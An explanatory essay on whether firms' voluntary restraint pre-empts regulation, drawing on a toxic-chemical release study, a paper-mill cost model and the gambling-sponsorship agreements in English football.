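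Restraint by one firm therefore seems to do little to reduce public demand for a law, and may increase it. Restraint by a whole industry may reduce demand, but the size of the effect is uncertain. But firms may not need to change public opinion if they can satisfy the people who write the laws or lead the campaigns. The first experiments found large effects in those groups, though Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their own studies provide little evidence about either group.

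### Toxic chemicals and the threat of a law

If firms restrain themselves to pre-empt laws, they should also do so more when a law is more likely. Maxwell and colleagues tested this using American factories' releases, between 1987 and 1992, of the 17 toxic chemicals that the 33/50 programme later targeted. Total releases fell by 40% over those years. Maxwell and colleagues treated the chemicals as unregulated and so counted the cuts as voluntary, but the law was already phasing out two of the chemicals.

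They measured the threat of a law by how many residents per thousand belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two conservation groups. A law should be easier to pass in states with many members, because these states have voters who care about pollution and an organisation ready to campaign. The average state had about 2.2 members per thousand residents.

Pollution may also affect membership, for example if people who care about nature move to cleaner states. To try to remove this effect, Maxwell and colleagues predicted each state's membership from other facts about it, including how educated its residents were and how many had voted Republican in 1988. They then tested whether states with higher predicted membership released less of the chemicals per dollar of output from the main polluting industries.

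The states with more members did pollute less. Each extra member per thousand residents was associated with a release rate lower by about 5% of the average. The difference is modest and barely statistically significant. Release rates were already falling by about 9% of the average each year, so membership accounts for little of the decline. In a separate comparison, states with more members also made larger cuts between 1987 and 1992.

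Membership in conservation groups is a weak measure of the threat of a new law, because the groups can reduce pollution in other ways. Their members can complain to a factory's managers, sue it, boycott its products or press officials to enforce existing laws more strictly. A factory that cleaned up for any of these reasons would look as if it had tried to pre-empt a new law.

Predicting membership from other facts about a state doesn't solve this problem, and it adds another, because the method works only if those facts affect pollution through membership alone. States with well-educated residents, for example, may also attract newer, cleaner factories. California is a particular worry because it had about five more members per thousand than its other characteristics would predict. The estimated effect of membership could therefore include the effects of anything else that made Californian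 industry cleaner, including the state's strict environmental laws.

The timing of the cuts offers some further support. Factories first had to report their releases for 1987, and those figures became public in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite research that found companies whose shares fell most at the news later cut their releases more than others in their industry. Investors may have feared new laws, but they may also have feared lawsuits or taken high releases as a sign of bad management.

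Even if the threat of a law caused all of these cuts, the figures would not show that the cuts prevented a law. To test that, researchers would need to compare the laws later passed in states where firms had made cuts of different sizes. Maxwell and colleagues have data on pollution but not on laws.

### How both sides can gain

If restraint does prevent a law, the public may still be better off, because getting a law passed is expensive. In the earlier example of the five paper mills, if the mills cut nothing, citizens would spend 27 million to win a law requiring a cut of five units of pollution. The mills could prevent that fight by cutting four units. The amounts below are in millions.

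| | Mills cut nothing and citizens fight | Mills cut four units and nobody fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of the cleaner river** | 75 | 64 |
| **Cost of the fight to citizens** | 27 | 0 |
| **Citizens' net gain** | 48 | 64 |
| **Cost to the mills** | 65 | 40 |

The river is dirtier without the law, but citizens are 16 million better off because they save the cost of the fight. The mills are 25 million better off.

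Maxwell and colleagues show that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. After the mills have cut four units, citizens could still fight for a law and end up with seven units, worth 91 million, for a net gain of 64 million. They don't fight only because the four units are worth as much to them as fighting would be. Fighting at this point is also worth more to them than fighting at the start would have been, because the law would add to the mills' voluntary cuts. Citizens who choose not to fight must therefore be better off than if the mills had done nothing.

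The result compares restraint with a costly fight, so it doesn't mean that firms choose the right amount of restraint. If fighting for a law would cost citizens 48 million, the mills need to cut only two units, and citizens gain 36 million from those cuts. A law would leave the river much cleaner and would be worth 75 million to citizens if it passed without a fight, but only 27 million after the cost of fighting for it.

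Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition law should let firms agree on pollution limits, because firms can pre-empt some laws only by making a pact. They also conclude that governments should be careful about subsidizing citizens' campaigns. When a fight costs citizens 12 million, the mills cut six units to prevent it, which is worth 84 million to citizens. If a subsidy reduced the cost to 3 million, the mills would fight instead of restraining themselves. Citizens would then gain 75 million from the law but spend 3 million on the fight, leaving them with 72 million, which is 12 million less than they had without the subsidy.

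But the same kind of subsidy can help citizens. If it reduced the cost of campaigning from 48 million to 27 million, the mills would cut four units instead of two, and citizens would gain 64 million instead of 36 million. The danger arises only where campaigning is already so cheap that the mills are close to giving up on restraint.

### When citizens lose

The model assumes that firms can't undo their restraint. Suppose instead that the mills cut four units, the campaign dissolves, and the mills later start polluting again. Citizens have no second chance to fight. If the 64 million is the present value of a permanently cleaner river at 10% interest, the restraint must last about 15 years to be worth the 48 million that citizens could have gained by fighting at the start.

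New filters in a paper mill may well last that long, but many marketing codes don't. American cigarette makers dismantled the enforcement of their 1964 code soon after adopting it. Citizens can campaign again when a promise fails, but they have to organise a second time and live with a polluted river in the meantime.

Citizens in the model also know exactly what firms have given up. If the mills cut only two units but persuade citizens that they have cut four, citizens don't fight, and they get benefits of 36 million instead of the 48 million they could have gained by fighting. The mills spend 20 million instead of 40 million. The experiment in which the public reacted the same way to large and small steps suggests that this could sometimes work. Even an honest firm might avoid a fight with a small step that it describes accurately, if voters don't realise how small the step is.

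Firms that have already made the cheap cuts lobby harder against the remaining ones. For citizens to be sure to gain in the model, this extra lobbying must also not make their own lobbying much less effective.

Suppose the mills cut two units and then lobby so hard that citizens could win only one more, worth 15 million. Citizens won't spend 27 million on that, so they again end up with 36 million instead of 48. Restraint has left them worse off by making the law harder to win. Maxwell and colleagues take no position on how the two sides' lobbying interacts, since theory gives no reason to expect one answer, and their data on toxic chemicals can't show which answer is right.

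The model also assumes that all citizens are identical, so the people who save the cost of a political fight also live with the pollution. In practice, a few campaigners may pay most of the 27 million. If the mills pre-empt the law, those campaigners save that money, while everyone else downstream loses the fifth unit of pollution cuts, worth 11 million in total. The total gain is the same, but most of the people affected are worse off.

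### The case against cheap promises

Critics of self-regulation usually assume that, without the firms' promise, the government would have passed a better law at little cost to the public, perhaps because a scandal had already drawn attention to the problem.

Such a government would require five units from the paper mills without any campaign, and these would be worth 75 million to citizens. If the mills instead promise two units and the government drops the bill, citizens lose 39 million, while the mills save 30 million plus anything they would have spent lobbying against the bill.

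Whether the public is better off therefore depends on how likely a good law was. Similarly, in Egorov and Harstad's boycott model, self-regulation hurts activists only if a regulator is active.

Supporters of self-regulation can reply that good laws are rarely easy to get. Political fights are expensive, and Maxwell and colleagues find that these fights tend to produce laws that are too weak, partly because free-riding weakens citizens' lobbying more than firms'. Restraint can also make a law easier to pass later by showing that compliance is affordable, which may be why people in some of the experiments became more supportive of regulation.

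The critics' case is strongest when a scandal has made a law unusually likely and the promise costs firms little. A legislature could then accept the promise but set a date for reviewing it and prepare a law in the meantime. The firms would have to keep their promise to avoid the law, and citizens would not have to start a second campaign from scratch.

### Gambling logos in English football

British betting companies introduced a "whistle-to-whistle" ban in 2019. They agreed not to show gambling commercials on television before 9 p.m. during live matches, or in the five minutes before and after them. Horse and greyhound racing were exempt.

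The ban covers only commercials in the breaks, so a gambling company can keep its promise while its logo still appears on shirts and pitch-side boards throughout a match. Researchers at the University of Bristol counted 13,262 gambling messages in football coverage during the restricted periods.

In April 2023, the Premier League's clubs agreed to remove gambling sponsors from the front of their match shirts, starting with the 2026/27 season. The league had consulted the government, which was reviewing the gambling laws. Two weeks after the clubs' agreement, the government published its plans for reform, which left sponsorship largely to sport's own codes. The timing fits the explanation that the clubs acted to pre-empt a law, but it doesn't show that ministers would have banned shirt sponsorship if the clubs had refused.

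The agreement let clubs sell the front of their shirts to gambling companies for three more seasons. Eight of the 20 clubs had a gambling company there when they made the agreement, and 11 did in 2025/26, the last season before the deadline. Some of that rise may be due to changes in the league's membership, since three clubs are replaced each year. But the agreement gave clubs no reason to stop early. At 10% interest, a three-year delay cuts the present cost of permanently giving up 10 million a year from 100 million to about 75 million.

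Shirt fronts also carried only 9.6% of the gambling messages in the University of Bristol's count. If those logos disappeared and nothing replaced them, a viewer who used to see 1,000 messages would still see 904. If sponsors moved half of the logos to sleeves and boards, the viewer would see 952.

Such counts may understate the benefit, because they weight a logo on a star player's chest the same as one on a distant board. Companies pay a great deal for the front of a shirt, presumably because people notice it. Fans also wear replica shirts long after the match, and a count of television coverage leaves that out.

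Even after the clubs' agreement, ministers moved in 2026 towards banning sponsorship by gambling companies that have no British licence. The agreement had still allowed these companies to buy space on shirt sleeves and advertising boards, which such a law would prevent. Licensed companies could continue to advertise there, so the agreement may still have held off a broader law.

Whether the public gained depends on what Parliament would otherwise have done. If it would have left shirts alone, viewers see somewhat less gambling advertising as a result, and the clubs and their sponsors bear the loss. If it would have banned all gambling sponsorship in football, the clubs gave up about a tenth of the gambling messages to keep the rest. Counts from the 2026/27 season could measure how much advertising moved to sleeves and boards, but they could not show what Parliament would have done.
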